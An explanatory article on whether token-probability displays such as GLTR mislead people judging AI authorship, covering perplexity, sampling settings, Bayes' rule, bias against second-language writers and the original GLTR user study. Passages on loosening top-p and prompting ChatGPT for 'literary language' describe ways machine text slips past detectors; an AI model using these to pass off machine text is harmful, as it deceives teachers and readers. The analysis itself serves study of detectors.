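# Do token-probability displays mislead people judging whether a text was written by AI?

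## What a token-probability display shows

A token-probability display colours each word of a text by how predictable it was to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People use these displays to judge whether a person or a machine wrote the text, because programs that write by predicting the next word mostly choose likely words, while people choose unlikely ones more often. Researchers at Harvard and IBM released the best-known display, GLTR, in 2019, and others have since used the same probabilities in detectors and experiments. The reader must still infer authorship from the colours, and can get it wrong even when the calculation behind them is exact.

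### Probability, rank, entropy and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens.

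The same calculation works on existing text. The program looks up the model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it. If the sentence continues "So long and thanks for your", the token probability of "your" is 0.15, and its token rank is 3 because two other words were more probable. The model that supplies these numbers is called the scoring model. It is often different from the model that wrote the text, if a model wrote it.

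Entropy measures, in bits, how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token. It equals minus the sum of p × log₂ p over all candidates, so it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. Eight equally likely candidates give 3 bits. If the four words above were the only candidates, the entropy would be about 1.75 bits. After "all" is added to the text, the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, and the entropy drops to about 1 bit. An improbable word in a display is therefore more notable where the model strongly favoured another word than where many words would have fitted.

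Perplexity summarises a whole text. Each token probability converts into bits by taking minus its base-2 logarithm, so that a probability of 0.5 becomes 1 bit and a probability of 0.25 becomes 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

If the four tokens of a text have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, and 2^1.5 is about 2.8, so each token was on average about as hard to predict as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower figure means a more predictable text.

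The average doesn't show how probability varies from token to token. A text with three tokens of probability 1 and a fourth of probability 1/64 also averages 1.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2.8, even though only the fourth token is surprising. A display's main advantage over a single score is that it shows where the unlikely token is.

These numbers depend on the scoring model as well as the text, so the colours in a display do too. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of the same textbook, scores one set of Wall Street Journal articles with three simple models. The perplexity is 962 for a model that uses only how common each word is, 170 for one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the preceding two. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) shows how a scoring model can be useful on text it did not write. It used GPT-2, a small and by now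 very old model, to score personal narratives before and after newer models rewrote them. Average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 after GPT-5.4 rewrote them, but only to 21.8 after Gemini 3.1 Pro did, a drop that would be hard to see in any one text.

### The GLTR interface

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) describe GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room), the tool that later work treats as the standard example. A user pastes in a text, and the tool scores it with the smallest version of GPT-2 or with BERT, a model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. By default, the tool colours each token by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything beyond.

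The user can switch to a colouring based on the ratio of the actual word's probability to that of the model's most probable word. In the textbook example, the ratio for "your" would be 0.15 divided by 0.44, or about a third. Three histograms above the text show the number of words in each colour, the distribution of those ratios, and the distribution of the entropies. Pointing at a word opens a tooltip that lists the model's five most probable candidates with their probabilities, and the rank and probability of the word that follows.

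A word's rank is a coarse measure of its probability. If 200 words are about equally likely at some point in a sentence, at half a percent each, ten will be green, ninety yellow and the rest red, despite having nearly the same probability. Plain-language accounts tend to overlook this. According to *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, green means a word was very predictable and purple means "the model wouldn't have predicted the word at all". But purple means only that the word ranked beyond 1,000, and a program sampling from the model's full list would sometimes produce such words.

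On the web page that introduced the tool, Strobelt and Gehrmann discuss several texts. A passage about unicorns, written by a larger, then unreleased version of GPT-2, has no purple and very little red, which they take as strong evidence that a machine wrote it. An abstract from the journal *Nature* has a lot of both colours. An automated Washington Post article is almost entirely green and yellow, except for the names of players and teams. They also note that the informative parts of a text are almost always red or purple. Subject matter therefore affects the colours too, which complicates Strobelt and Gehrmann's reading of them. A report full of names and technical terms will have more red than a bland one, whoever wrote it.

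Inferring who wrote a text from its colours requires an assumption about how machines write. Gehrmann and colleagues assume that most systems choose high-probability tokens more often than people do. Improbable words tend to make text incoherent, so developers exclude them or make the system favour more probable ones. If a program may choose only among its 40 most probable tokens, a display that uses the same model and context will show only green and yellow. People write under no such limit. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that typical cut-offs would exclude between 8% and 18% of the tokens that human writers choose, and finds machine text systematically more predictable than human text. The assumption therefore still has a real basis seven years later, but it describes only a tendency in machine writing and doesn't imply that a predictable text came from a machine.

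### Colours and attribution highlights

Unlike a detector, which is a program that outputs a label or a score for whether a text is machine-written, GLTR gives no verdict. Some tools explain a detector's verdict with attribution highlights, which mark the words that influenced it most. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compares three methods of producing such explanations: LIME, SHAP and Anchor. All three estimate influence by altering the text and recording how the detector's output changes.

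GLTR's colours and attribution highlights can look much the same on screen, but they can point in opposite directions. One example in that paper is the rule that if a document contains the word "delve", the detector will predict "machine" in 70% of cases. If "delve" was improbable at its place in the sentence, GLTR would colour it red or purple, which by GLTR's logic hints at a human author. An attribution highlight would mark the same word as a reason for the verdict "machine". Both could be correct, because the GLTR colour shows how predictable the word was to a scoring model, while the highlight shows how a particular detector behaves.

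A token-probability display reveals more about a detector's verdict when the detector also uses token ranks. *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) includes one such detector in its comparisons, a simple classifier trained on GLTR's measurements. The colours show the inputs to a detector of this kind, but not how much weight it gave each measurement.

### Three questions put to readers

Experiments on these displays differ in what they ask people to do, and much confusion in the literature comes from running the tasks together.

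- *Who wrote this text?* Gehrmann and colleagues showed students a mixture of news articles and machine-written texts and asked which were real. (With the colours, correct answers rose from 54% to 72%.)
- *Is the detector's verdict right?* Koike and colleagues showed people a verdict along with the evidence for it and asked whether the verdict was correct. By design, half of the verdicts were wrong.
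- *What will the detector say?* Schoenegger and colleagues had 36 people with a computer science background study a detector's decisions and then predict its decisions on other documents, before and after seeing explanations. The instructions told them not to guess the true author. Researchers call this task forward simulation.

If a detector wrongly labels a student's essay as machine-written, someone who has learned to predict the detector perfectly will predict that label, and will wrongly accuse the student if they also believe it. How often this happens depends on the detector. One detector in Schoenegger's experiment was right about 74% of the documents, so a person who could predict it perfectly and adopted its answers would also be right 74% of the time. Half of the verdicts Koike used were wrong, so the same person would do no better than chance with them.

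Judging who wrote a text and judging whether a detector's verdict is correct are more closely related, since anyone who knows who wrote a text can tell whether the verdict is right. But scores on the two tasks can't be compared directly, because a person shown a verdict can simply accept it. Accepting an accurate detector's verdicts gives a high score for authorship but exactly 50% in Koike's test, which measures how well people catch mistakes rather than how well they judge a text unaided.

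Research in another field also shows directly that results on one task can fail to carry over to another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People asked to predict the AI's decision scored 64% with either explanation. When other people judged the meals themselves and the AI's advice was wrong, those shown similar meals were right 63% of the time and those shown ingredient lists 48%. The prediction task alone would have suggested that the explanations were equally good. Asking people which they liked would have been even more misleading, because most of those judging meals preferred the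 ingredient lists. The study tested judgements of meals rather than text, and its participants were paid online workers, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### What counts as misleading

A false positive is a human-written text judged to be machine-written, and a false negative is the reverse. The two errors harm different people. Koike and colleagues say that false positives put web writers' careers at risk and can ruin students' academic standing. A false negative lets someone pass off machine text as their own.

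How much to trust an accusation of AI use depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all those being judged. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 out of 10,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the others, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. The same arithmetic applies to readers judging a text from a coloured display, since they also make errors. Schnell also separates several claims that people tend to merge: that a text resembles machine output, that a machine produced it, that a particular person used one, and that this person broke a rule. Each claim after the first needs further evidence. A display's colours are direct evidence only of resemblance.

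Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a feeling. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance. Both mistakes are easy to identify with a detector but harder with a token-probability display, which contains no verdict to accept or reject. The display's colours may accurately reflect the scoring model's probabilities even when the reader draws a false conclusion from them. Here, overreliance means treating the colour pattern as a verdict, such as by concluding that a machine wrote a text because it is mostly green.

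A display can therefore mislead people even when everything it shows is true. We can test whether it does by comparing judgements made with the display to judgements made without it. In the clearest case, people identify fewer authors correctly when they use it.

A display also misleads if it shifts errors onto human writers, and a rise in overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose readers judge 50 human and 50 machine texts. Without the display, they wrongly accuse 20 of the human writers of using AI and miss 30 of the machine texts, so their accuracy is 50%. With it, they wrongly accuse 30 writers and miss 10 machine texts, which raises their accuracy to 60%. In a class where only 1% of the essays are machine-written, the same error rates would mean that the display lowers accuracy from about 60% to about 40%.

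In the remaining case, a display raises readers' confidence without raising their accuracy, so they are wrong as often as before but more willing to act on what they believe. An experiment can detect this only if it records how sure people are as well as whether they are right. In the meals experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations, and they also made better decisions (74% correct against 68%), so the extra trust had some basis. Ingredient lists produced more trust than similar meals did, but not more accurate decisions.

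## When word probabilities reveal who wrote a text, and when they do not

A token-probability display can help a reader judge authorship only if people and machines differ in how often they choose improbable words. They do differ, and one well-measured cause is how programs choose words from a model's predictions. But the size of the difference depends on settings the reader can't see, and some human writing is as predictable as machine-generated text.

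### How sampling leaves a trace

Developers usually adjust the model's list of candidate tokens before the program picks one, to keep out words that would make the text incoherent. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, such as the top 50. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.9, so the group is small where one word is far more probable than the rest and large where many words would fit. Both methods truncate the list by giving every other token a probability of zero. Developers can also set a temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A T below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones but removes none.

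People often choose words that truncation would remove. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias and colleagues took 5,261 human-written samples of fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and checked whether various truncation settings would have kept each token the writer used. Averaged over five open models, a top-10 limit would have excluded 18% of the writers' tokens, and a top-50 limit or top-p at 0.9 would have excluded 8%. Other settings fall outside that range, with top-p at 0.95 excluding only 4% and top-p at 0.6 excluding 29%. The exclusions fall mostly on content words. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, a top-10 limit removed 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

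GLTR colours a token green if it is in the model's top 10, so the top-10 figure means that about 82% of the tokens in an average human text would be green if one of these five models did the scoring. GLTR's own model is smaller and would probably colour somewhat fewer of them green, but human writing still normally has a lot of green. The evidence for a machine is how much greener a page is than normal human writing.

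A program can detect the difference well. Garcés Arias and colleagues gave simple classifiers only two measurements of each text, its average log probability and the variety of its word sequences, and the classifiers reached an average AUC of about 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained only on the output of GPT2-XL, from 2019, still averaged 0.95 on text from newer open models. But the texts were short and in English, and the newest generators in the study are well behind today's. The researchers conclude that such classifiers detect "likelihood-constrained generation" rather than machine text in general.

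That qualification matters because the constraint is easy to loosen. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, had one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, respond to the prompts behind 2,000 human texts under 37 different settings. Some of the average perplexities were:

| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Machine, temperature 0.5 | 2.6 |
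| Machine, temperature 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Machine, top-p 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Human | 14.3 |
| Machine, top-p 0.95 | 19.1 |
| Machine, full list at temperature 1 | 38.1 |

Raising top-p from 0.9 to 0.95 was enough to move the machine text from less surprising than the human average to more surprising. With no adjustment, the machine text was far more surprising than the human text, and a display would have shown more red in it. Under certain settings, some detectors that had been nearly perfect fell to an AUC of 0.01, meaning they almost always ranked machine text as more human than human text. Very loose settings produce nonsense that a reader would notice, but top-p at 0.95 does not, and someone looking at a pasted text cannot tell which setting produced it.

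The original test of GLTR's measurements used settings that favoured them. Gehrmann and colleagues compared 50 articles from each of six sources. The human sources were children's books, the New York Times and scientific abstracts. The machine sources were GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 limited to its top 40 tokens, and the Washington Post's automated reporting system. They trained a simple classifier on four of the sources and tested it on the remaining two. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.87 using the share of words in each of GLTR's four colours, 0.71 (±0.25) using the average token probability, and 0.63 using plain word counts. The colours therefore helped distinguish machine text from human text in 2019, when the machine text came largely from GPT-2 with truncated or low-temperature sampling and a smaller GPT-2 did the scoring. The direction of the signal can also change, since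 Gehrmann and colleagues note that Lavergne and others had found the opposite pattern in the machine text of 2008.

### A probability is half of a ratio

The display shows how probable a text is under one model. Authorship depends on a comparison between two probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

P(machine | text) / P(human | text) = [P(text | machine) / P(text | human)] × [P(machine) / P(human)]

The last factor is the base rate, written as odds. The likelihood ratio before it contains all the evidence from the text itself. A display doesn't estimate the ratio's denominator, and it estimates the numerator only roughly because the scoring model is usually not the model suspected of writing the text.

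Suppose a machine would end a job application letter with a certain polite sentence once in 20 letters, and human applicants would do so once in 22. The sentence is very predictable, so the display will show it in green, but it is almost useless as evidence because the machine is only 1.1 times as likely as a person to write it. Now suppose a machine would write a certain odd sentence once in 10 million letters, and a person once in 100 million. The display will show many of its words in red, even though the sentence favours machine authorship by 10 to 1.

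The two halves of the ratio are also hard to distinguish. A language model learns from human writing, so its probabilities approximate how people in general write as well as how a machine writes. Machine text differs from the training data mostly because of steps after this initial training, such as truncation, a low temperature, or further training that gives a chatbot its manner. The probabilities from a scoring model like GPT-2 don't reflect those steps.

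### Correcting for context

Detectors that use token probabilities have found a partial remedy, which is to compare each word with what the model would have predicted at that point. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, define the score

d = (log P(text) − μ) / σ

The program holds the text fixed and draws alternative tokens from the model at every position. The mean of their log probabilities is μ, and the standard deviation is σ. Because −μ is the entropy summed over all positions, the numerator is the text's log probability plus that entropy.

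A word with a probability of 1/64 has a log probability of −6 bits. If the entropy at that position is 6 bits, the word contributes −6 + 6 = 0, since it is exactly as surprising as a typical choice there. If the entropy is 1 bit, it contributes −5, and the writer has passed over a much more obvious word. Colouring by raw probability gives the word the same colour in both cases. Colouring by rank can do worse, because where the entropy is 1 bit, the word could easily be the model's third most probable, and GLTR would colour it green.

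In Bao's experiments, machine texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0. When the model that wrote the texts also scored them, the corrected score had an average AUC of 0.99 over five open models, against 0.87 for plain log probability. On GPT-4 texts scored by a much smaller model, the AUCs were 0.91 for the corrected score and 0.82 for plain log probability. Plain log probability also did worse on text from larger models. Its AUC fell from 0.91 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for the 20-billion-parameter NeoX, even though each model scored its own text. The corrected score still depends on how the text was sampled. If a model samples from its full, unadjusted list of token probabilities and then scores the text with the same context, the chosen tokens are on average exactly as probable as the alternatives, so the expected score is 0, about the same as for human text.

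Binoculars, a detector that Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates its score by division, whereas Fast-DetectGPT uses subtraction. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) describes the score as the ratio of the text's perplexity to the cross-entropy between two similar models. The cross-entropy measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other, on average, at the same positions. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less than the perplexity does.

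A plain colour overlay makes no such correction. GLTR's tooltip, histograms and alternative colouring provide some of the information needed, but the reader would have to combine it for every word, and the default colours don't show that this is necessary. According to the research group Epoch AI, which tested three commercial detectors in 2026, Pangram is a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity at all, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across a text.

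### Human writing that looks green

The best-known cases where word probabilities fail to reveal who wrote a text involve famous texts. A July 2023 Ars Technica article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, explained why detectors had labelled the US Constitution as machine-written. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, told the magazine that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many models, so the models learn to generate similar text. Pangram, which has a commercial interest in criticising perplexity, gives the Bible, the Declaration of Independence and *Frankenstein* as further examples. For all these texts, P(text | machine) is high, but so is P(text | human), because people often quote and copy them. Most readers would recognise the Constitution and ignore the colours, but they would be less likely to recognise a paragraph from a software licence or an old sermon.

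Predictable passages in AI-generated text also have mixed origins. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) tried to trace such passages to the training data. About 20% of them matched few enough documents for a person to check by hand, some were stock phrases that occur in many documents, and others had no exact match. A display can therefore show the same run of green for copied text, clichés and ordinary fluent prose.

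Some professions require predictable prose. European patent law requires claims to be clear and concise, and Banerjee (2026) argues in *The Perplexity Trap* that this pushes human drafting into the same low-perplexity range as machine text. Banerjee tests three detectors on 500 granted telecommunications patents and 500 machine-written counterparts, because patent offices now have a reason to screen for machine-written text. Human-written safety notices, standard contracts and laboratory methods should also have low perplexity, since an unexpected word in them is usually a mistake.

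The most serious case is writing in a second language, because many people do it and the false positives fall on one group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. All seven labelled the same 18 TOEFL essays as machine-written, and those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

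Liang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to change the vocabulary of the human-written essays. Enriching the word choice of the TOEFL essays to sound more native cut their false positive rate from 61% to 12%, while simplifying the American essays raised theirs from 5% to 57%. Perplexity rose in the first case and fell in the second. The researchers also found lower perplexity in abstracts of machine-learning papers from non-English-speaking countries, all submitted before ChatGPT existed. These results are good evidence that plainer vocabulary lowers perplexity and makes false positives more likely. However, the 61% rate is an old result from a small sample and detectors mostly built on GPT-2.

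A much larger test found a weaker effect. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, including 10,664 by English learners. Most detectors flagged learners' essays more often than other students', but the difference was usually small. It was statistically significant and accounted for at least 5% of the variation their analysis explained in only four detectors. Seven detectors disproportionately flagged essays by non-White learners, while only one disproportionately flagged essays by White learners.

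The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Stowe and colleagues held perplexity and essay length constant in their main analysis. If detectors flag learners because their essays have low perplexity, holding perplexity constant removes the effect that Liang and colleagues reported. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because several detectors showed small gaps even before the adjustment: the average scores of learners and other students differed by 0.02 or less in Binoculars and in both versions of Fast-DetectGPT. But those detectors correct for context. Ghostbuster, which builds its measurements from the plain token probabilities that a display colours, was one of the four detectors with a marked effect, and none of the 16 detectors tested relied on such probabilities alone. For a colour overlay, Liang and colleagues' 2023 result remains the more relevant warning, although the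 size of the effect today is unknown.

Li and Wan appear to contradict both studies. They found that most detectors, including one built on GLTR's measurements, were more accurate for learners than for native speakers. GLTR's adjusted accuracy was 84% for the least proficient group and 72% for native speakers. But these figures combine human essays with machine essays written to imitate each type of writer, and there were 12 machine essays for every human one. A detector that labelled every essay as machine-written would score 92% on that measure. The result mainly shows that machine imitations of learners are easier to catch, and it is weak evidence of how often real learners are falsely accused.

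### Machine writing that looks red

A chatbot chooses each token according to P(token | prompt, earlier tokens), but people usually paste its text into a display without the prompt, so the display can only calculate P(token | earlier tokens). If a user asks for a bedtime story about a lighthouse keeper who collects tax forms, "tax" is close to certain for the chatbot when it reaches that point. A scoring model that hasn't received the request gives the word a very low probability, and the display colours it red. A reader will then take the word as evidence of a human writer, although the idea came from the user's prompt.

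Gehrmann and colleagues identified this limitation in 2019. Their early checks suggested that the influence of a hidden opening passage faded quickly, but current chatbots can follow an instruction about style or subject through a whole text. Liang and colleagues reduced detection rates through prompts alone, without altering the sampling or editing the text by hand. They had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, and the best detectors caught all of them. When they then asked it to "elevate the provided text by employing literary language", perplexity rose significantly and no detector caught more than 13%. A similar request for technical language cut the best detection rate on scientific abstracts from 68% to 28%.

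Word probabilities are also less reliable evidence of authorship when the scoring model differs from the generator. GLTR scores text with the small GPT-2, which is a poor substitute for any chatbot people use today. Garcés Arias and colleagues scored one human-written news passage from January 2026 with two models. 25% of its tokens fell outside the top 10 under GPT2-XL but only 15% did under the newer Qwen2-7B, so a reader would see noticeably more yellow and red with the older model. When Bao and colleagues scored text with a substitute model instead of the generator, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.97, and that of its predecessor, DetectGPT, fell from 0.96 to 0.87.

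Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by a machine, so the question of which one wrote them has no correct answer. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, a 2026 study that relied on GPTZero, acknowledges that the distinction is "excessively dualistic". Editing with AI can also shift the colours in either direction. The TOEFL essays were less likely to be flagged after ChatGPT edited them, so more machine involvement made them look more human. When newer models rewrote personal narratives in the experiment described earlier, perplexity fell instead. A display might show a pasted AI paragraph as a green block in a redder essay, but a paragraph of standard phrases that the student wrote would look the same.

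### What one coloured word is worth

A single purple word in a green paragraph is very weak evidence that a human wrote it, even though the word stands out. In GLTR's own validation, words outside the model's top 100 predictions, which are shown in red or purple, were 2.4 times as frequent in human text as in machine text. Even under those favourable conditions, one such word shifts the odds towards a human author by a factor of only 2.4. A green word shifts the odds even less, because humans and models both produce green words most of the time.

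The evidence comes from adding up many such small shifts. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum over the tokens:

log ratio = Σ log [P(token | machine, earlier tokens) / P(token | human, earlier tokens)]

If 82% of a person's words are green, as in the top-10 figure above, and 90% of a certain machine's are, each green word multiplies the odds that the machine wrote the text by 0.90/0.82, or about 1.1. Each word of another colour multiplies them by 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

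| Text | Green words | Other words | What the colours favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 18 | 2 | Machine, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 words | 180 | 20 | Machine, by about 150 to 1 |
| 200 words | 164 | 36 | Human, by about 360 to 1 |

The 20-word text and the first 200-word text have the same proportion of green, but the short one provides almost no evidence of who wrote it. The two longer texts strongly support opposite conclusions, although their green counts differ by only 16 words out of 200. GLTR's histogram would show the counts, but a reader would struggle to tell the two coloured texts apart, and neither would look unusual. These figures also exaggerate the evidence because they treat words as independent, when a name or a stock phrase can turn several words the same colour at once.

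A longer text gives better evidence of who wrote it if the quantity added up over its words is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the words are if an AI wrote them with how probable they are if a person did. With raw word probabilities, a longer text only gives a more precise measure of how predictable it is. GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* nonetheless tells users that word probabilities compound over hundreds of words into "a clear picture of the origin of this document". A long extract from the Bible would look strongly like AI writing by this measure, because language models can predict its words very well.

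The reader also needs to know how much green indicates AI writing, and no general cut-off exists. The same help page suggests that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to be human, but the human texts that Dubois and colleagues measured averaged 14. A cut-off applies only to one scoring model and one kind of text. Li and Wan reproduce figures from a large benchmark in which a detector built on GLTR's measurements wrongly flagged 99% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. A person judging colours by eye also uses a cut-off, but doesn't know where it lies on that scale.

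### From a green page to a probability

Suppose a reader has found a good cut-off for calling a text "mostly green", one that 90% of machine texts and 10% of human texts meet. The likelihood ratio of a mostly green text is then 0.90/0.10, or 9. If 5% of the texts are machine-written, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 machine texts, of which 45 are mostly green, and 950 human texts, of which 95 are. Only 45 of the 140 mostly green texts, about 32%, are machine-written, so a reader who accuses the author of every mostly green text of using AI will be wrong about two times in three.

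The colours are still informative in this example. A mostly green page raises the probability of a machine author from 5% to 32%, which would justify a closer look. Most texts aren't mostly green, and each of those has less than a 1% chance of being machine-written, which would be a strong reason to leave its author alone. If half of the texts were machine-written, a mostly green page would be 90% likely to come from a machine.

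The 10% is an average over all human writers, but the failures described above mean it won't hold for every group. If the 1,000 texts come from a class of second-language students, and half of the human-written ones look mostly green, then 475 human texts and 45 machine texts will look mostly green. A mostly green text from that class then has about a 9% chance of being machine-written, although the display looks the same as before.

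## Readers judging authorship with and without the colours

Even informative colours help only if readers can interpret them. In the 2019 paper that introduced GLTR, students judged authorship much more accurately with the display, and the gain is too large to be luck. But the published figures don't show how much of it came from the colours, or whether the students also mistook more human writing for AI text.

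### The GLTR experiment

Gehrmann and colleagues recruited 35 volunteers from a university class in natural language processing, the field that produces systems like GPT-2. The students first saw five texts without the colours and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. After a brief tutorial on the overlay, they judged five more texts with the colours on. Each set contained two texts from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, one from Heliograf (the Washington Post's automated reporting system) and two from the New York Times.

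Students judged authorship correctly 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% with them. The gain of 18.1 points remained highly significant when the researchers controlled for whether a student was a native speaker and how difficult they found the task. The researchers assigned texts to the two rounds at random for each student, so easier texts in the second round can't explain the gain. If we treat all 175 answers in each round as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 8 to 28 points.

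Although the students as a group became much more accurate with the display, only 42.1% said that it had made them more accurate, and 37.1% said it helped them identify fakes faster. This suggests that the colours didn't give most students an inflated view of their own ability. The published results don't show whether the students became surer of their wrong answers, because they include no confidence rating for each judgement.

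### The false positives behind 72.3%

Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who answered "fake" every time would score 60%. The students scored below 60% without the colours and 72% with them.

Greater suspicion alone can't explain the second figure, 72.3%. If students call a share s of the texts fake without knowing which ones are, their expected accuracy is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s). This is at most 60%, when they call every text fake. The students must therefore have been able to tell machine texts from human ones to some extent.

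How many human texts they wrongly called fake is another matter. If c is the share of machine texts they caught and f is the false positive rate, then

0.6 × c + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 0.723

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If the students were equally accurate on both kinds of text, c is 0.723 and f is 0.277. If they caught every machine-written text, 0.4 × (1 − f) = 0.123, so f is about 0.69. The last column below applies the same error rates to a set of texts of which only 5% are machine-written.

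| Possible pattern with the colours | Machine texts caught | Human texts called fake | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if 5% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 54% | 0% | 72% | 98% |
| Equal accuracy on both kinds | 72% | 28% | 72% | 72% |
| Every machine text caught | 100% | 69% | 72% | 34% |

Gehrmann and colleagues report no separate error rates for the second round, so any of these patterns could have produced their result. Under the last pattern, a teacher with 95 honest students would wrongly suspect 66 of them. The students in the study gave 70 answers about New York Times articles with the colours on, and counting the wrong ones would show which pattern occurred.

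In *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, a survey of the field, Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) judged that GLTR makes it easy to flag machine text but hard to be confident that a text is *not* machine-written. If the students had the same difficulty, their false positive rate was probably nearer 69% than 0%. But the survey gives no error rates to support this judgement, so the judgement is only a reason to doubt the most favourable pattern.

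### Trust rates that do not match the accuracy

The paper gives more detail about the first round, and its figures conflict. Without the colours, the students trusted 56.0% of all the texts, including 68.6% of those from Heliograf and 51.4% of those from GPT-2. With 35 students, those percentages convert into whole numbers of answers:

- The students trusted 98 of the 175 texts.
- They trusted 24 of the 35 Heliograf texts and 36 of the 70 GPT-2 texts, which makes 60 machine texts.
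- The other 38 trusted texts must be New York Times articles, out of 70.

The students trusted 38 human texts and correctly doubted 45 machine texts, so they were right in 83 of 175 cases, or 47.4%. The paper reports 54.2%, which may be the accuracy on human texts alone (38 out of 70, or 54.3%), but this is a guess. The paper also says 42.1% of students felt more accurate, which doesn't match a group of 35, since 14 students would be 40.0% and 15 would be 42.9%. Perhaps a different number of people answered that question.

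If 47.4% is correct, the gain was 25 points rather than 18, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the case for the display. On these figures, though, the unaided students caught 43% of the machine texts and wrongly suspected 46% of the human ones, which means they could not tell them apart. A false positive rate of 28% with the colours would be a clear improvement on that 46%, while a rate of 69% would be much worse.

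### Practice, teaching and colours

Every student judged the plain texts first, and no group did a second round without the colours. By the second round, the students had practised on five texts and had a tutorial, either of which could have helped them.

*ArguGPT* (2023), a study of argumentative essays, gives a rough idea of how much practice might contribute. In it, 43 people judged two sets of ten essays with no display. From the first set to the second, their accuracy rose from 48% to 56% on machine essays and by about 4 points on human essays. The average gain of 6 points is a third of the gain Gehrmann and colleagues reported. But practice did not help one group in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), who judged 17 pairs of texts without being told the answers and showed no improvement from the first pair to the last.

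The tutorial may have mattered more than practice. It showed students one human passage and one machine passage, both labelled and coloured. The machine passage came from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, the same setting that produced two of the three machine texts in each round. Just before the test, then, the students saw how green this generator's text looks. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Clark and others in which only one of three kinds of brief training, training with examples, significantly improved accuracy.

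This teaching makes the paper's claim that accuracy rose "without any prior training" hard to accept as it stands. The participants were also studying language processing, so they probably understood ideas like token rank more easily than a schoolteacher or an editor would.

Some of what the students learned had little to do with the colours. They noticed that machine texts rarely vary how they refer to a person, so a character called Pérez is always "Pérez" and never "he". They also noticed that Heliograf's sentences often share a structure. Gehrmann and colleagues credit the tool with prompting these observations, which is plausible, but a teacher could point out both patterns on an uncoloured page.

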